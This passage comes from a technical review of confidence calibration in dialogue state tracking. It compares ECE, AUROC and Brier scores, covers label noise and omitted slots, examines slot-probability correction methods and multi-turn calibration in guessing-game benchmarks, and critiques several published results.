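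Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each score level, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each level is from the overall accuracy a, and higher is better. The last term depends only on how often the system is right.

AUROC compares every right output with every wrong one. With c⁺ for the confidence of a random right output and c⁻ for that of a random wrong one, and with half credit for ties, as in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), it is

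AUROC = Pr(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ · Pr(c⁺ = c⁻)

A developer may care more about how many errors go uncaught at a given workload. Suppose the system handles every output with a confidence of at least γ and asks about the rest. Coverage is the share of outputs it handles, and risk is the error rate within that share. Lowering γ traces the risk–coverage curve. With a useful score, risk starts low and rises as the system handles outputs with lower confidence.

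### Two trackers compared

Two hypothetical trackers each fill ten slots and get eight right. Tracker A gives all ten values a confidence of 0.8. Tracker B gives 0.99 to the eight right values and 0.91 to the two wrong ones.

| Measure | Tracker A | Tracker B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten equal-width bins | 0 | 0.174 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.166 |
| Error rate at 80% coverage | 20% on average | 0% |

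All of B's scores fall in the top bin, where average confidence is 0.974 and accuracy is 0.8, so its ECE is 0.174. Pairing each right value with each wrong one gives 16 pairs. A gives both values in every pair the same score, while B always gives the right value the higher score.

Tracker A is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish wrong values from correct ones. If the system must ask the customer to confirm two values, it can only pick them at random. Tracker B is overconfident, but with a threshold of 0.95, the system asks the customer to confirm exactly the two wrong values. The average risk over coverage levels from 10% to 100% is 0.20 for A and 0.03 for B.

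The Brier scores are almost equal, but for different reasons. A's reliability and resolution are both zero, so its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.160. B has a reliability term of 0.166, nearly all of it from the two confident errors, and a resolution of 0.160, the highest possible at this accuracy. A developer could correct B's numbers by recalibrating them on labelled dialogues, but recalibration can't make A more informative because A's confidence is always the same.

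### AUROC does not measure calibration

Some dialogue papers confuse discrimination with calibration. In their abstract, Sun and colleagues use AUROC to test calibration, "with higher AUC indicating better calibration", although their methods section correctly describes it as a measure of discrimination. They also take the higher AUROC after fine-tuning as a sign of better calibration. When the model had no worked examples in its prompt and did no self-probing, fine-tuning Llama 3 raised the AUROC of the token-probability score from 0.624 to 0.722 but left the ECE at 0.164. Combining that score with two others by linear regression then cut the ECE to 0.018, while AUROC barely moved, to 0.725. The regression therefore improved the calibration, but a reader who saw only the AUROC results would credit fine-tuning, which had improved the ranking.

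A score can have a low ECE and still be worse than others at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several scores on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. Recalibrated verbalised confidence had the lowest ECE, 0.033, largely because it stayed close to that base rate. In nine of ten test conditions it never went above 0.50. A score based on consensus among a model's answers had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Verbalised confidence was still more informative than a constant, which would have had a Brier score of 0.202. A benchmark of reasoning models, *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), likewise found that the best-calibrated methods were not necessarily the best at identifying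 correct answers.

Researchers disagree about which quality should take priority. In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) argue that calibration metrics such as ECE should play no part in judging a finished system and only help a developer decide whether to add a recalibration step. To compare systems, they recommend a proper scoring rule, divided by the score of a system that always outputs the base rate. On that scale A gets 1.00 and B gets 1.04, so B looks slightly worse than always outputting the base rate. This comparison is fair if the system must act on the raw scores, because a fixed threshold of 0.9 would accept both of B's errors. It underrates B if the developer can recalibrate first. Ferrer and Ramos therefore also measure how much recalibration would improve the score. For B, recalibration would bring the score from 1.04 down to zero, at least on these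 ten values.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* takes nearly the opposite position, arguing that AUROC is less interpretable and less useful for deployment than calibration. It recommends reporting a calibration score with every benchmark result. For choosing which slots to confirm, good ranking seems harder to achieve than good calibration, since a few hundred labelled dialogues may be enough to correct the scores' values but not their order. Calibrated values matter more when a developer calculates the threshold from how bad an error is relative to a confirmation question.

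### Slots, turns and conversations

Anyone evaluating confidence in a dialogue system has to decide whether one output is a single slot value or the whole dialogue state. Suppose each of the train task's six slot values has a 0.95 chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the whole state is right with probability 0.95⁶, or 73.5%. If the errors always fall in the same turns, this rises to 95%, and if they never coincide, it falls to 70%. A score of 0.95 can therefore be calibrated for slots but badly overconfident for states.

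The lowest slot confidence, which van Niekerk and colleagues use for the whole state, would be 0.95 here. If the slot scores are accurate, this rule can overstate the chance that everything is right but never understate it. Averaging is usually worse. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme tested both rules on SMCalFlow, a dataset in which a digital assistant turns each request, such as a question about tonight's appointments, into a short program. They combined the confidences of a program's tokens into one score. For the language model BART-large, ECE was 0.062 with the minimum and 0.169 with the mean. For T5-large it was 0.083 and 0.180. The mean hides doubtful tokens among the many easy brackets and keywords. (A third parser, MISO, did about equally well with both rules.)

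Calibrated scores for each step of a conversation do not determine how often the whole task succeeds, because errors at different steps tend to be related.

Values carried over from earlier turns make a test set look larger than it is. In the corrected MultiWOZ labels of Ye and colleagues, an average turn sets 1.18 slots, so a seven-turn conversation contains about eight new values. If a test scores the full state after every turn, and no value replaces another, it counts about 33 values. A wrong number of passengers counts seven times if the mistake occurs in the first turn, but once if it occurs in the last. Scoring each value only in the turn that sets it avoids this. Testing the full state can still be useful because the database query uses all of it, but the repeated values are not independent evidence.

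Missing values are easy to overlook when evaluating confidence scores. Sun and colleagues label each slot-value pair in the output as right if it appears in the true state and wrong otherwise. If the customer asks for a train on Tuesday and the model leaves out the day, there is no pair to score. The state is wrong, yet ECE and AUROC can both be perfect on the remaining pairs. Because the missing day has no confidence score, no threshold on the scores will make the system ask about it.

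Scoring every slot, including the empty ones, would include omissions in the test, but most of the cases would be easy. The tracker STAR has 98.85% slot accuracy, so a constant confidence of 1.0 would give it an ECE of only 0.012. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns more generally that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. It is probably better to test filled and empty slots separately.

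### When the labels are wrong or too narrow

Wrong labels change the measured accuracy in a bin and leave the confidence where it was. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, a thesis that mostly concerns medical images, works out the effect for random label errors. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other k − 1 values, and the true accuracy in the bin is A, then the measured accuracy is approximately

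Ã = (1 − ε) · A + ε/(k − 1) · (1 − A)

If the day of travel has seven possible values and 10% of its labels are wrong, a bin with a true accuracy of 0.95 appears to have an accuracy of 0.856, so a perfectly calibrated tracker looks overconfident by more than nine points. A bin with a true accuracy of 0.30 drops by only two points, to 0.28. The distortion is greatest at high confidence, where the system acts without asking. A developer who knows ε can solve the equation for A, the true accuracy. Penso also found that temperature scaling fitted to noisy labels can leave a network worse calibrated than before.

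MultiWOZ's errors are not random in this way, and a tracker trained on similar labels may be marked correct when it repeats them. The effect of the errors also depends heavily on whether scoring is by slot or by turn. The corrections in version 2.4 changed only 2.1% of the slot labels in the validation and test sets (counting empty slots), but they affected about 40% of the test turns. Under exact matching, a tracker whose states all agreed with the corrected labels would be marked correct on only about 60% of the test turns in version 2.1. If it justifiably gave every state a confidence of 1.0, its turn-level ECE would be about 0.40.

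The effect of label errors on AUROC depends on whether they correlate with the confidence score. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that uncorrelated errors pull AUROC towards 0.5 at worst and do not favour any method, while correlated errors can change which method ranks highest. The paper's main example is answer length. Some automatic grading rules mark long answers down, and multiplied token probabilities also fall with length, so the score seems to predict mistakes that the grading rule created. Length alone did well as a confidence score under several such rules. It came last when language models graded the answers, and their grades agreed best with those of human graders on 450 samples.

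The same thing could happen with slot values. Ye and colleagues found names written both with and without a leading "the", as in "the Peking restaurant". If exact matching marks the longer form wrong, and that form has a lower product of token probabilities, the product will look better at finding errors than it is.

Accepting several spellings removes part of this problem. For tool calls and database queries, an evaluator can go further and compare the results they return. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme did this for database questions and found the model T5-base much less overconfident than under exact matching, which had rejected some valid queries over details such as single instead of double quotes. But this comparison can also accept wrong queries. If no train runs on the requested day, any mistaken search that also finds nothing would count as correct. Running each query against several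 test databases reduces such accidental matches.

A simple way to check label quality is to have a second model label the same items. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) did this for a decision model called Laya, whose original labels also came from a language model. The two sets of labels agreed on 1,028 of 1,065 items, and restricting the test to those items lowered ECE only from 0.143 to 0.138. This suggests that labeling errors had little effect on the measured ECE, although two language models can make the same mistake.

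### Weaknesses of ECE

ECE depends on how the scores are binned. With twenty equal-width bins instead of ten, Tracker B's wrong values fall into a separate bin and its ECE rises from 0.174 to 0.190. For Laya's published scores, ECE ranged from 0.133 to 0.156 under five binning rules, although two recalibrated versions kept the same rank under all five. Verbalised confidence is especially sensitive to binning because models often state the same few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 mostly stated values such as 90, 95 and 100 on a general knowledge test, and that its ECE with ten bins and with twenty differed by up to about 13% in relative terms.

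Errors inside one bin can also cancel. Suppose half the values in a bin have a confidence of 0.81 and are always right, while the other half have a confidence of 0.89 and are right 70% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, even though the values with higher confidence are right less often. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) constructed an extreme case of this with an ECE of 0.003. Smoothed reliability diagrams, which *ConfidenceBench* includes, avoid the jumps at bin edges.

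Small samples inflate ECE, because chance differences between confidence and accuracy count as error in either direction. A calibrated tracker that assigns every value a confidence of 0.8 will show an average ECE of about 0.10 on samples of ten values and 0.01 on samples of a thousand. Estimating one bin's accuracy to within five points, with 95% confidence, can take about 385 independent values. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme use adaptive bins, which are wide where scores are dense and narrow where they are sparse. This balances the noise of small bins against the blurring of large ones.

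A confidence score can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for some subgroups. On the corrected MultiWOZ test set, STAR got the train part of the state right in 90.4% of turns and the hotel part in 69.1%. With equal numbers of both, a constant confidence of 0.80 would have an ECE of almost zero, despite being 11 points overconfident about hotels and 10 points underconfident about trains. Language can matter as much as domain. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that two multilingual models were much worse calibrated in other languages than in English at every number of bins tested. Lin and colleagues found calibration errors of opposite sign early and late in an agent's run, which largely cancelled out when pooled. Since ECE tends to be higher in small groups, the signed gap between confidence and accuracy is often a safer way to compare them.

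### What an evaluation should report

Most published evaluations leave calibration out. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* examined the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

A useful report on a dialogue system first states whether it counted slots, turns or conversations, which version of the labels it used, whether it counted carried-over values again, and how it treated empty slots. It also gives the tracker's accuracy and the number of omitted values, because the confidence scores cover neither. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting a calibration error, a proper scoring rule and a ranking measure together, after finding that the three ranked the same confidence methods differently. A reliability diagram with the number of outputs in each bin and a risk–coverage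 curve would show developers how the system performs at a particular threshold. ECE should be reported with its binning rule and at least one alternative, and the main results should also be broken down by domain and slot.

Margins of error should be calculated by resampling whole conversations with all their turns. Resampling single slot values would count a mistake carried across turns as several independent mistakes and make the results look too precise. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses a similar method for questions with several answers each, drawing whole questions at random and keeping their answers together.

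Every table should also include a baseline that always gives the same confidence, equal to the tracker's accuracy a on the validation data. If accuracy on the test set is similar, this baseline will have an ECE near zero, an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of about a(1 − a), which is 0.16 at 80% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. A slightly stronger baseline uses each slot's own validation accuracy, which separates easy slots from hard ones without using the conversation. Sun and colleagues report neither baseline. A constant might well have matched the ECE of 0.018 that they reached with the combined score, so only the AUROC of 0.725 shows that the score is more informative than the average accuracy.

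## How well do the scores find errors in a dialogue state?

Confidence scores find some of the errors in a dialogue state but miss many others. In 2024, Sun and colleagues found that the token probabilities of a fine-tuned model ranked a correct slot-value pair above a wrong one about 72% of the time. GPT-4's stated confidence did so only 52% to 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. None of their scores covered slots the tracker had left out. Later work improved on this by giving every slot a probability and by training models on their own mistakes.

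### Four scores on MultiWOZ 2.2

Sun and colleagues tested GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model, which the paper calls Mistral 7B in the text and Mistral Nemo in a table. They also fine-tuned Llama and Mistral on training dialogues from MultiWOZ and SGD, another collection of task-oriented dialogues. They tested each model with and without three worked examples in the prompt. A search program picked these examples from the training set for their similarity to the last two utterances. The models are several generations old, so their accuracy is mainly of historical interest, but the differences between kinds of score are still informative.

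The table gives results without worked examples or self-probing. The combined score is the linear regression on the other three.

| Model | Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.345 |
| Llama 3 | Stated confidence | 0.561 | 0.364 |
| Llama 3 | Product of token probabilities | 0.624 | 0.164 |
| Llama 3 | Combined | 0.655 | 0.032 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 | Stated confidence | 0.506 | 0.310 |
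| Fine-tuned Llama 3 | Average log-probability | 0.514 | 0.265 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 | Product of token probabilities | 0.722 | 0.164 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 | Combined | 0.725 | 0.018 |

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4 tracked dialogue state more accurately than Llama, with a JGA of 36.1% against 14.7%, but its stated confidence was nearly useless for finding errors. Worked examples raised its JGA to 40.8%, but its AUROC stayed between 0.52 and 0.54. Its ECE was above 0.30 in every test.

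A rough calculation shows how useful these AUROC values are for deciding which pairs a system should ask about. Suppose that 12% of the pairs are wrong, and that the scores of right and wrong pairs follow normal distributions with the same spread. If the system asks about the 20% of pairs with the lowest scores, it catches about 45% of the errors at an AUROC of 0.725, and roughly one question in four is about a real error. At an AUROC of 0.54, it catches 24% of the errors, barely more than the 20% it would catch by choosing pairs at random.

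The average log-probability ranked pairs almost at random. This is surprising because it uses the same kind of token probabilities as the product, and dividing by length should rarely make a ranking nearly random. Its AUROC and ECE are also identical to three decimals for Llama before and after fine-tuning, although the two versions produced very different states. The calculation or the table seems likely to contain an error, so the result is weak evidence against length-normalised scores.

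Self-probing helped most with the untuned Llama model. One extra query per turn raised the AUROC of its stated confidence from 0.561 to 0.597 and cut ECE from 0.364 to 0.205. A separate query for each slot used more compute and improved them less, to 0.566 and 0.351. Sun and colleagues recommend one query per turn because the two versions differed by less than 0.05. That is true of most of the AUROC values, but this model's ECE values differ by 0.146.

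The highest AUROC, 0.766, came from the fine-tuned Llama model with worked examples, slot-level probing and the combined score. This result is hard to attribute to the probing, because the scores based on token probabilities also change in the self-probing results, even though a later query can't alter the probabilities of a state that the model has already written. Adding the worked examples also lowered the fine-tuned model's JGA from 44.6% to 35.8%.

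### What the regression changed

For the fine-tuned Llama model, as noted earlier, the regression mostly corrected the scale of the token-probability score and hardly changed the ranking.

The correlations between the scores and correctness support this reading. In the Llama tests without worked examples or self-probing, the correlation was 0.335 for the product of token probabilities, 0.062 for the average log-probability, 0.015 for stated confidence and 0.336 for the combined score. The square of 0.336 is about 0.11, so the combined score could have a Brier score at most about 11% lower than that of a constant score equal to the tracker's accuracy.

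The regression improved the ranking when the other scores added useful information. AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.655 for untuned Llama and from 0.609 to 0.662 for untuned Mistral, whose stated confidence was better than chance. For fine-tuned Mistral after turn-level probing, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.438, so wrong pairs tended to get higher confidence than right ones. Combining the scores still raised AUROC from 0.669 to 0.704, probably because a regression can give a misleading score a negative weight.

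### Confidence labels that ignore correctness

Fine-tuning made token probabilities better at detecting errors but made stated confidence worse, lowering its AUROC from 0.561 to 0.506. A likely cause is that the training labels depended on how hard a turn looked.

These labels didn't depend on whether the tracker was right, and the training data had two other faults. The labels seem to have applied to whole turns, since in the sample prompts the departure and destination of one request both have a confidence of 0.9517. A model can't learn from such labels to be confident about the stations but unsure about the number of passengers. The training states were also the reference states, so apart from labelling errors the model saw only correct pairs, and nothing in the data linked low confidence to mistakes.

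Sun and colleagues also conclude that including confidence scores in fine-tuning significantly improved tracking, but no experiment in the paper isolates this effect. Llama's JGA rose from 14.7% to 44.6%, but the fine-tuned model had also learned from the correct states of thousands of training turns, which could account for the whole gain. Testing the claim would require a third model, fine-tuned on the same states without the confidence scores.

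### Slots that the tracker leaves out

Sun and colleagues' scores can't flag a slot that the tracker leaves out. *Know Your Mistakes* (Dey, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens with an ordinarily fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on MultiWOZ 2.4. The model left out at least one slot in 23.7% of turns, about twice the 12.2% in which it included a slot that should not have been there.

Wrong states also weaken later checks that rely on them. *TRACER* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) used partial dialogues to predict which dialogues would fail, and its AUROC fell from 0.741 with correct states to 0.617 with generated ones.

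Dey and colleagues add a small classifier to the language model, which they call an accountability head. It takes φ, the model's vector of activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any of the state. A single linear layer converts φ into one number for each of MultiWOZ's 30 slots, and a sigmoid turns each number into a probability:

p = σ(W·φ + b)

Here pₛ is the probability that slot s belongs in the state. With it, an empty slot again has its own probability, as it did in list-based trackers.

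The head learns from a binary cross-entropy loss, where yₛ is 1 if the slot is in the correct state and 0 if it is not:

L_head = −(1/|S|) · Σₛ [yₛ · log pₛ + (1 − yₛ) · log(1 − pₛ)]

The paper prints the last factor as (1 − log pₛ), which must be a misprint, because the loss for an absent slot would then fall without limit as the slot's probability approached zero. The full training loss is the usual next-token loss plus λ times L_head, and a λ of 0.25 worked best on MultiWOZ.

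The head made the tracker more accurate even without using its probabilities. Llama's JGA rose from 64.34% to 67.13%, and the other two models gained about as much. The two versions differ only in the added loss, so this comparison has the control that the earlier study lacked. Dey and colleagues suggest that learning which slots are relevant makes the state easier to generate.

### Deleting and adding slots

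The correction procedure first deletes every slot in the generated state whose probability is below 0.1. It then selects the missing slots whose probability is at least 0.5. For each one, it appends the slot's name to the state and has the model continue from there to generate a value.

In one MultiWOZ dialogue, a user wants a cheap place to stay and turns down the first suggestion because they want to be in the west of the city. The system then offers Finches Bed and Breakfast, and the user says okay and asks about free wifi. The model generates this state:

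- hotel-area = west
- hotel-pricerange = cheap
- hotel-internet = yes
- hotel-type = hotel

The head gives hotel-type a probability of 0.06, so the procedure deletes it. The head gives the missing slot hotel-name a probability of 0.72, so the procedure adds the slot's name and the model completes it with "finches bed and breakfast", which makes the state correct.

The same procedure can also damage a correct state. Another user asks for a Tuesday train after 3:15 pm and rejects a 15:00 departure from Cambridge as too early. The model correctly records the day and time, but the head gives train-departure a probability of 0.75, and the procedure adds Cambridge, which only the system had mentioned. This wrong addition has a higher probability than the right one in the hotel example, so no single threshold would get both cases right.

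Varying the thresholds shows the trade-off for Llama on the test set:

| Correction | JGA | Turns with an extra slot | Turns with a missing slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.13% | 13.17% | 18.28% |
| Delete below 0.1 | 68.15% | 11.16% | 18.92% |
| Delete below 0.3 | 67.24% | 8.24% | 22.86% |
| Add from 0.9 | 67.55% | 13.59% | 17.19% |
| Add from 0.5 | 69.31% | 16.39% | 12.11% |
| Add from 0.4 | 68.97% | 18.28% | 10.74% |
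| Delete below 0.1, add from 0.5 | 70.51% | 12.83% | 14.44% |

Adding slots accounts for most of the gain, as expected when omissions are the more common error. It also requires fairly little extra computation, since the model generates extra values in only 7.5% of turns at a threshold of 0.5. Dey and colleagues chose both thresholds on the validation set to maximise JGA, which counts every wrong state equally. A higher threshold for adding slots might be better for a booking system if an invented constraint does more harm than a missing one.

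The head estimates whether a slot belongs in the state, not whether its value is correct. If a customer asks to leave from Norwich and the tracker writes Harwich, the departure slot can still rightly have a probability of 0.99. Dey and colleagues regard wrong values as a minor problem, and their figures partly support this. After correction, 29.5% of turns are still wrong, and extra or missing slots can explain at most 27.3% of turns. Wrong values are therefore the only error in at least 2.2% of turns.

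The paper reports neither ECE nor AUROC for the slot probabilities, so the evidence that they are useful is the gain in accuracy from self-correction. That gain was 3.4 points for Llama but only about 1.2 for Mistral and Gemma. The paper describes Llama's 70.51% as state of the art, but that comparison excludes trackers trained on extra synthetic data, including STAR, which scored 73.6% on the same test set.

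### Asking a simulated user

Dey and colleagues also tested what happens when the system asks the user about a suspected error instead of correcting it alone. GPT-4o mini played the user. It read the conversation and one suspicious slot-value pair, then agreed or disagreed that the pair was right. For a suspected invention, it could also supply a different value. The system deleted or added slots according to the answers.

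| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the head | Self-correction | Simulated confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.34% | 67.13% | 70.51% | 70.78% |
| Mistral 7B | 65.86% | 68.58% | 69.84% | 70.21% |
| Gemma 7B | 62.12% | 65.05% | 66.27% | 66.32% |

Confirmation was only slightly better than self-correction. A real customer knows which station they want to leave from, but the simulator had only the transcript, much like the tracker. Confirmation questions also can't correct errors that the head doesn't flag.

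The paper treats these results as a lower bound because it assumes a cooperative human would answer better than the simulator. That assumption fails for a user who says yes to everything, keeping every doubtful slot and accepting every proposed addition. The result would be the same as adding slots scoring 0.5 or higher and deleting none. For Llama, that correction reached 69.31%, about 1.5 points below the simulated user. Even a careless user would therefore get most of the benefit in this test, because most of the proposed additions were apparently right.

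### Training on the tracker's own mistakes

If a model learns little about its errors from labels based on difficulty, it should learn more from labels based on correctness. Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing LLM Reliability via Explicit Knowledge Boundary Modeling*. They ran the tracker on 1,000 training examples, compared its output with the reference states, and labeled each correct slot-value pair "sure" and each wrong pair "unsure". They left the wrong values uncorrected in the training data so that the model would learn about its own reliability rather than the task.

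The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on MultiWOZ 2.4. The untrained tracker had a precision of 72.5% over all its pairs.

| Source of the label | Pairs marked unsure | Precision of "sure" pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own statement, untrained | 87.3% | 86.0% |
| Agreement among ten samples | 69.3% | 80.1% |
| Average token probability, threshold 0.8 | 36.5% | 80.1% |
| P(True) | 14.6% | 72.8% |
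| Training on its own mistakes | 32.7% | 94.0% |
| The same, then preference training | 27.7% | 93.6% |

The pairs that P(True) accepted were about as accurate as the tracker's output as a whole, so it did no better than chance here. Token probabilities marked 36.5% of pairs as unsure, and those pairs contained a little over half of the errors. When the untrained model stated its own confidence, it marked nearly every pair as unsure, and 14% of the few it marked as sure were still wrong. GPT-4 had the opposite problem in the earlier study, where it gave high confidence numbers.

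After training, the model marked about a third of its pairs as unsure, and 94% of the rest were right. Part of this gain comes from better tracking. Counting pairs with either label, the tracker produced 92% of the correct slot-value pairs, up from 78%, even though nobody had corrected its mistakes. One plausible reason is that an "unsure" label lets a model include doubtful slots it would otherwise omit. That would also reduce missing slots without a separate classifier.

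A stronger tracker makes for a fairer comparison. When Zheng and colleagues started from a Llama model already fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, 4.2% of the pairs accepted by token probability were wrong. After both stages of reliability training, the figure was 2.3%. The advantage is much smaller in percentage points, but it still removes almost half of the remaining errors. (Precision can also rise simply because a method accepts fewer pairs, so this comparison is incomplete without the share marked unsure.)

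Zheng and colleagues then passed the uncertain pairs to a second model, which reasoned about each one and kept, corrected or removed it. With the stronger tracker, this gave a JGA of 71.5%, against 67.4% when they used token probabilities to choose the pairs to review. Reviewing every pair from the ordinary tracker gave only 63.2%, probably in part because the second model also changed correct values. Good confidence labels can therefore make automatic review more accurate and reduce the computation it needs.

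The two labels are less flexible than a probability. A developer can't require 99% certainty for a payment and 80% for a timetable search when both values are labelled "sure". Changing how strict the labels are requires new training or another score within each group.

### When the state is a program

Confidence scores can be very good at finding errors in dialogue systems that translate each request into a short program instead of filling slots. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme scored each program from three parsers, BART-large, T5-large and MISO, by its least certain token. They called a request "hard" if any of the three scores fell below a cut-off, which was 0.86 for the SMCalFlow dataset. BART-large got 62.7% of the hard requests right, compared with 96.2% of the others. The hard requests made up 40% of the test requests.

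By these figures, about 87% of BART-large's mistakes were in the hard group. Under the same assumptions as before, a score with an AUROC of 0.725 would catch only about two thirds of the errors at that workload. This is a loose comparison of whole programs with single slots, and of a panel of three parsers with one tracker. Still, the parsers were trained on more than 100,000 examples, and token probabilities from well-trained models seem to be quite informative about mistakes.

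The same kinds of model were much less reliable on SQL queries, where all were substantially overconfident. The smaller SQL training sets don't explain this. When Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme trained T5-small on 7,794 SMCalFlow examples, the size of one SQL training set, its token-level ECE rose from 0.013 to 0.024, still well below the 0.076 it had on the SQL data.

Unfamiliar requests may be part of the explanation. As requests became less like the training data, confidence fell along with accuracy on SMCalFlow, but on the SQL data confidence rose while accuracy tended to fall. Each SQL query also depends on the layout of its database, which varies between databases. A dialogue agent that has to call unfamiliar tools faces a similar problem, so good calibration on a fixed set of rail slots may not carry over to it.

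Some miscalibration would also be hard to correct afterwards. BART's accuracy did not rise steadily with its confidence, and it was overconfident in one region near the top of the scale, where many of the tokens were parentheses and other common symbols. Platt scaling can't fix a region where higher confidence goes with lower accuracy. Slot-value pairs in a structured format contain similar punctuation, which is a reason to leave punctuation out when combining token probabilities.

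### Slot probabilities without a written state

In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) show that slot probabilities can also be used to find and repair errors in systems that write a database query without first recording a dialogue state. They leave the language model unchanged and train a linear probe on its activations just before it writes the query. The probe estimates the probability that each slot should appear in the query, and Platt scaling calibrates these estimates.

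The correction resembles that of Dey and colleagues, with more safeguards. A program adds a missing slot if the slot's probability is above 0.70, taking the value from what the user wrote. It marks a slot for deletion if the probability is below 0.50, but keeps the slot if the user's words still support it. It leaves the model's choice unchanged between these two thresholds.

The values come from the text because the activations at that point show which slots matter much better than they show the exact values. Across eight models, a probe identified the right value in only 18% to 31% of cases from the activations just before the query, but in 96% to 99% from those at the words where the user had given the value three turns earlier.

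Dokme and Heck tested the method on five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each working through 1,000 goals with a simulated user. The share of exactly correct queries rose from 31.8% to 62.1%. The program repaired 40% of the wrong queries and preserved 96.5% of the correct ones. A separately trained tracker repaired the same share but preserved only 65% of the correct ones, which suggests that editing doubtful slots is safer than rebuilding the whole state.

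The thresholds again set the balance between repairs and damage. With 0.90 for adding and 0.30 for deleting, the program preserved 99.5% of correct queries but repaired only 27% of wrong ones. With 0.50 for both, it preserved 92% and repaired 42%. A third setting, between these two, seems the best. Compared with it, using 0.50 for both raises the repair rate by less than two percentage points and lowers the preservation rate by almost five.

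Dokme and Heck also tested whether the method needed the probe or would work as well with the text rules alone. On recorded turns, the full method got 70.8% of queries exactly right for a Qwen model and 64.0% for a Llama model. Versions that used only the text rules, shuffled the probe's outputs or chose edits at random reached at most 58.6% for Qwen and 50.9% for Llama. On 4,490 human-written turns, the full method improved queries by 15.8 points on average and made a correct query wrong in about 1% of turns.

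The probe was weakest when the model favoured a wrong value for a missing slot, a case where Dey and colleagues' head is also weak. The program restored 13% of these omissions, compared with 83% when the model's activations supported the missing slot and the model did not favour a wrong value for it.

Better queries raised task completion by less, from 27.2% to 37.1%. Even with queries built from the correct state, the system completed only 42.3% of tasks, so most of the remaining failures came from other parts of the system, which slot scores do not cover.

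## Does confidence stay reliable as the conversation goes on?

Most confidence scores are poorly calibrated over several turns, and pushback from the user makes them worse. A good score would rise when the user gives useful information and stay the same when the user merely pushes back. If the Norwich customer adds that two people are travelling, the score for bookpeople = 2 should jump from 0.30 to nearly 1. If someone asks an assistant which county Norwich is in and then replies "Are you sure?", the score should stay the same because the right answer hasn't changed.

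### Guessing games with a hint in every turn

Zhang, Yang and colleagues used guessing games to test whether confidence rises with information, because every turn adds something useful and every answer is clearly right or wrong. In one game, a language model gives a hint about a secret city each turn. A second model guesses the city and reports whether other cities would also fit. The game ends only when the guess is right and no other city fits, so a lucky guess doesn't end it early. In one example, the answer is Bogor, Indonesia, and the hints are that the city is in Asia, inland, in the tropics and in Southeast Asia. Another game, based on Twenty Questions, uses yes-or-no questions about things such as a television.

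The researchers kept only the games that reached the answer, which left 1,625 turns about 223 cities and 1,848 turns about 226 other things. They then replayed these transcripts to four models, which made a guess after every turn, and scored each guess in several ways. For P(Sufficient), a score they introduced, they asked the model whether the information so far was enough to conclude that the answer was exactly the current guess. The model replied A for yes or B for no, and the score was the probability of A. For P(True), they asked only whether the guess was true.

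Games differ in length, so the researchers give turn i of a game with L turns the position i/L and sort all turns into B groups by position. Their calibration measure, InfoECE, is

InfoECE = (1/B) · Σ_b |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where acc(b) and conf(b) are the accuracy and average confidence in group b. Kendall's τ measures whether confidence rises over a dialogue by comparing every pair of turns:

τ = (pairs where confidence rises − pairs where it falls) / all pairs

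The scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 form six pairs. The later score is higher in five pairs and lower in one, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A τ of 1 means confidence rises at every turn.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B. InfoECE is in percentage points, so 5.27 is 0.053 on the scale used for ECE earlier.

| Score | InfoECE, cities | τ, cities | InfoECE, Twenty Questions | τ, Twenty Questions |
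|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 65.52 | 0.17 | 59.63 | 0.18 |
| Stated after reasoning | 70.16 | 0.18 | 58.39 | 0.34 |
| Agreement among samples | 56.88 | 0.03 | 32.99 | 0.29 |
| P(True) | 79.97 | 0.03 | 67.82 | 0.41 |
| P(Sufficient) | 5.27 | 0.82 | 13.05 | 0.48 |

Across the four models, InfoECE was mostly between 40 and 80 for stated confidence and P(True). Both confidence estimates were far too high. For example, Llama 70B named the right city in only 19% of turns, yet its P(True) was close to certainty.

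P(Sufficient) was less well calibrated with the other three models, with InfoECE ranging from 27 to 35 on the city game. With Qwen2.5 72B on Twenty Questions, it was slightly worse than P(True), at 45.86 against 42.12. Agreement among samples was better calibrated than P(Sufficient) in five of eight comparisons on two sets of quiz questions, which have a single answer from the start but become easier with each clue.

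The 5.27 figure needs some caution, because an appendix gives 34.70 for what seems to be the same model and game, and 3.82 for the smaller Llama 8B. The average confidences elsewhere in the paper are consistent with 5.27, so the appendix has probably swapped the two models.

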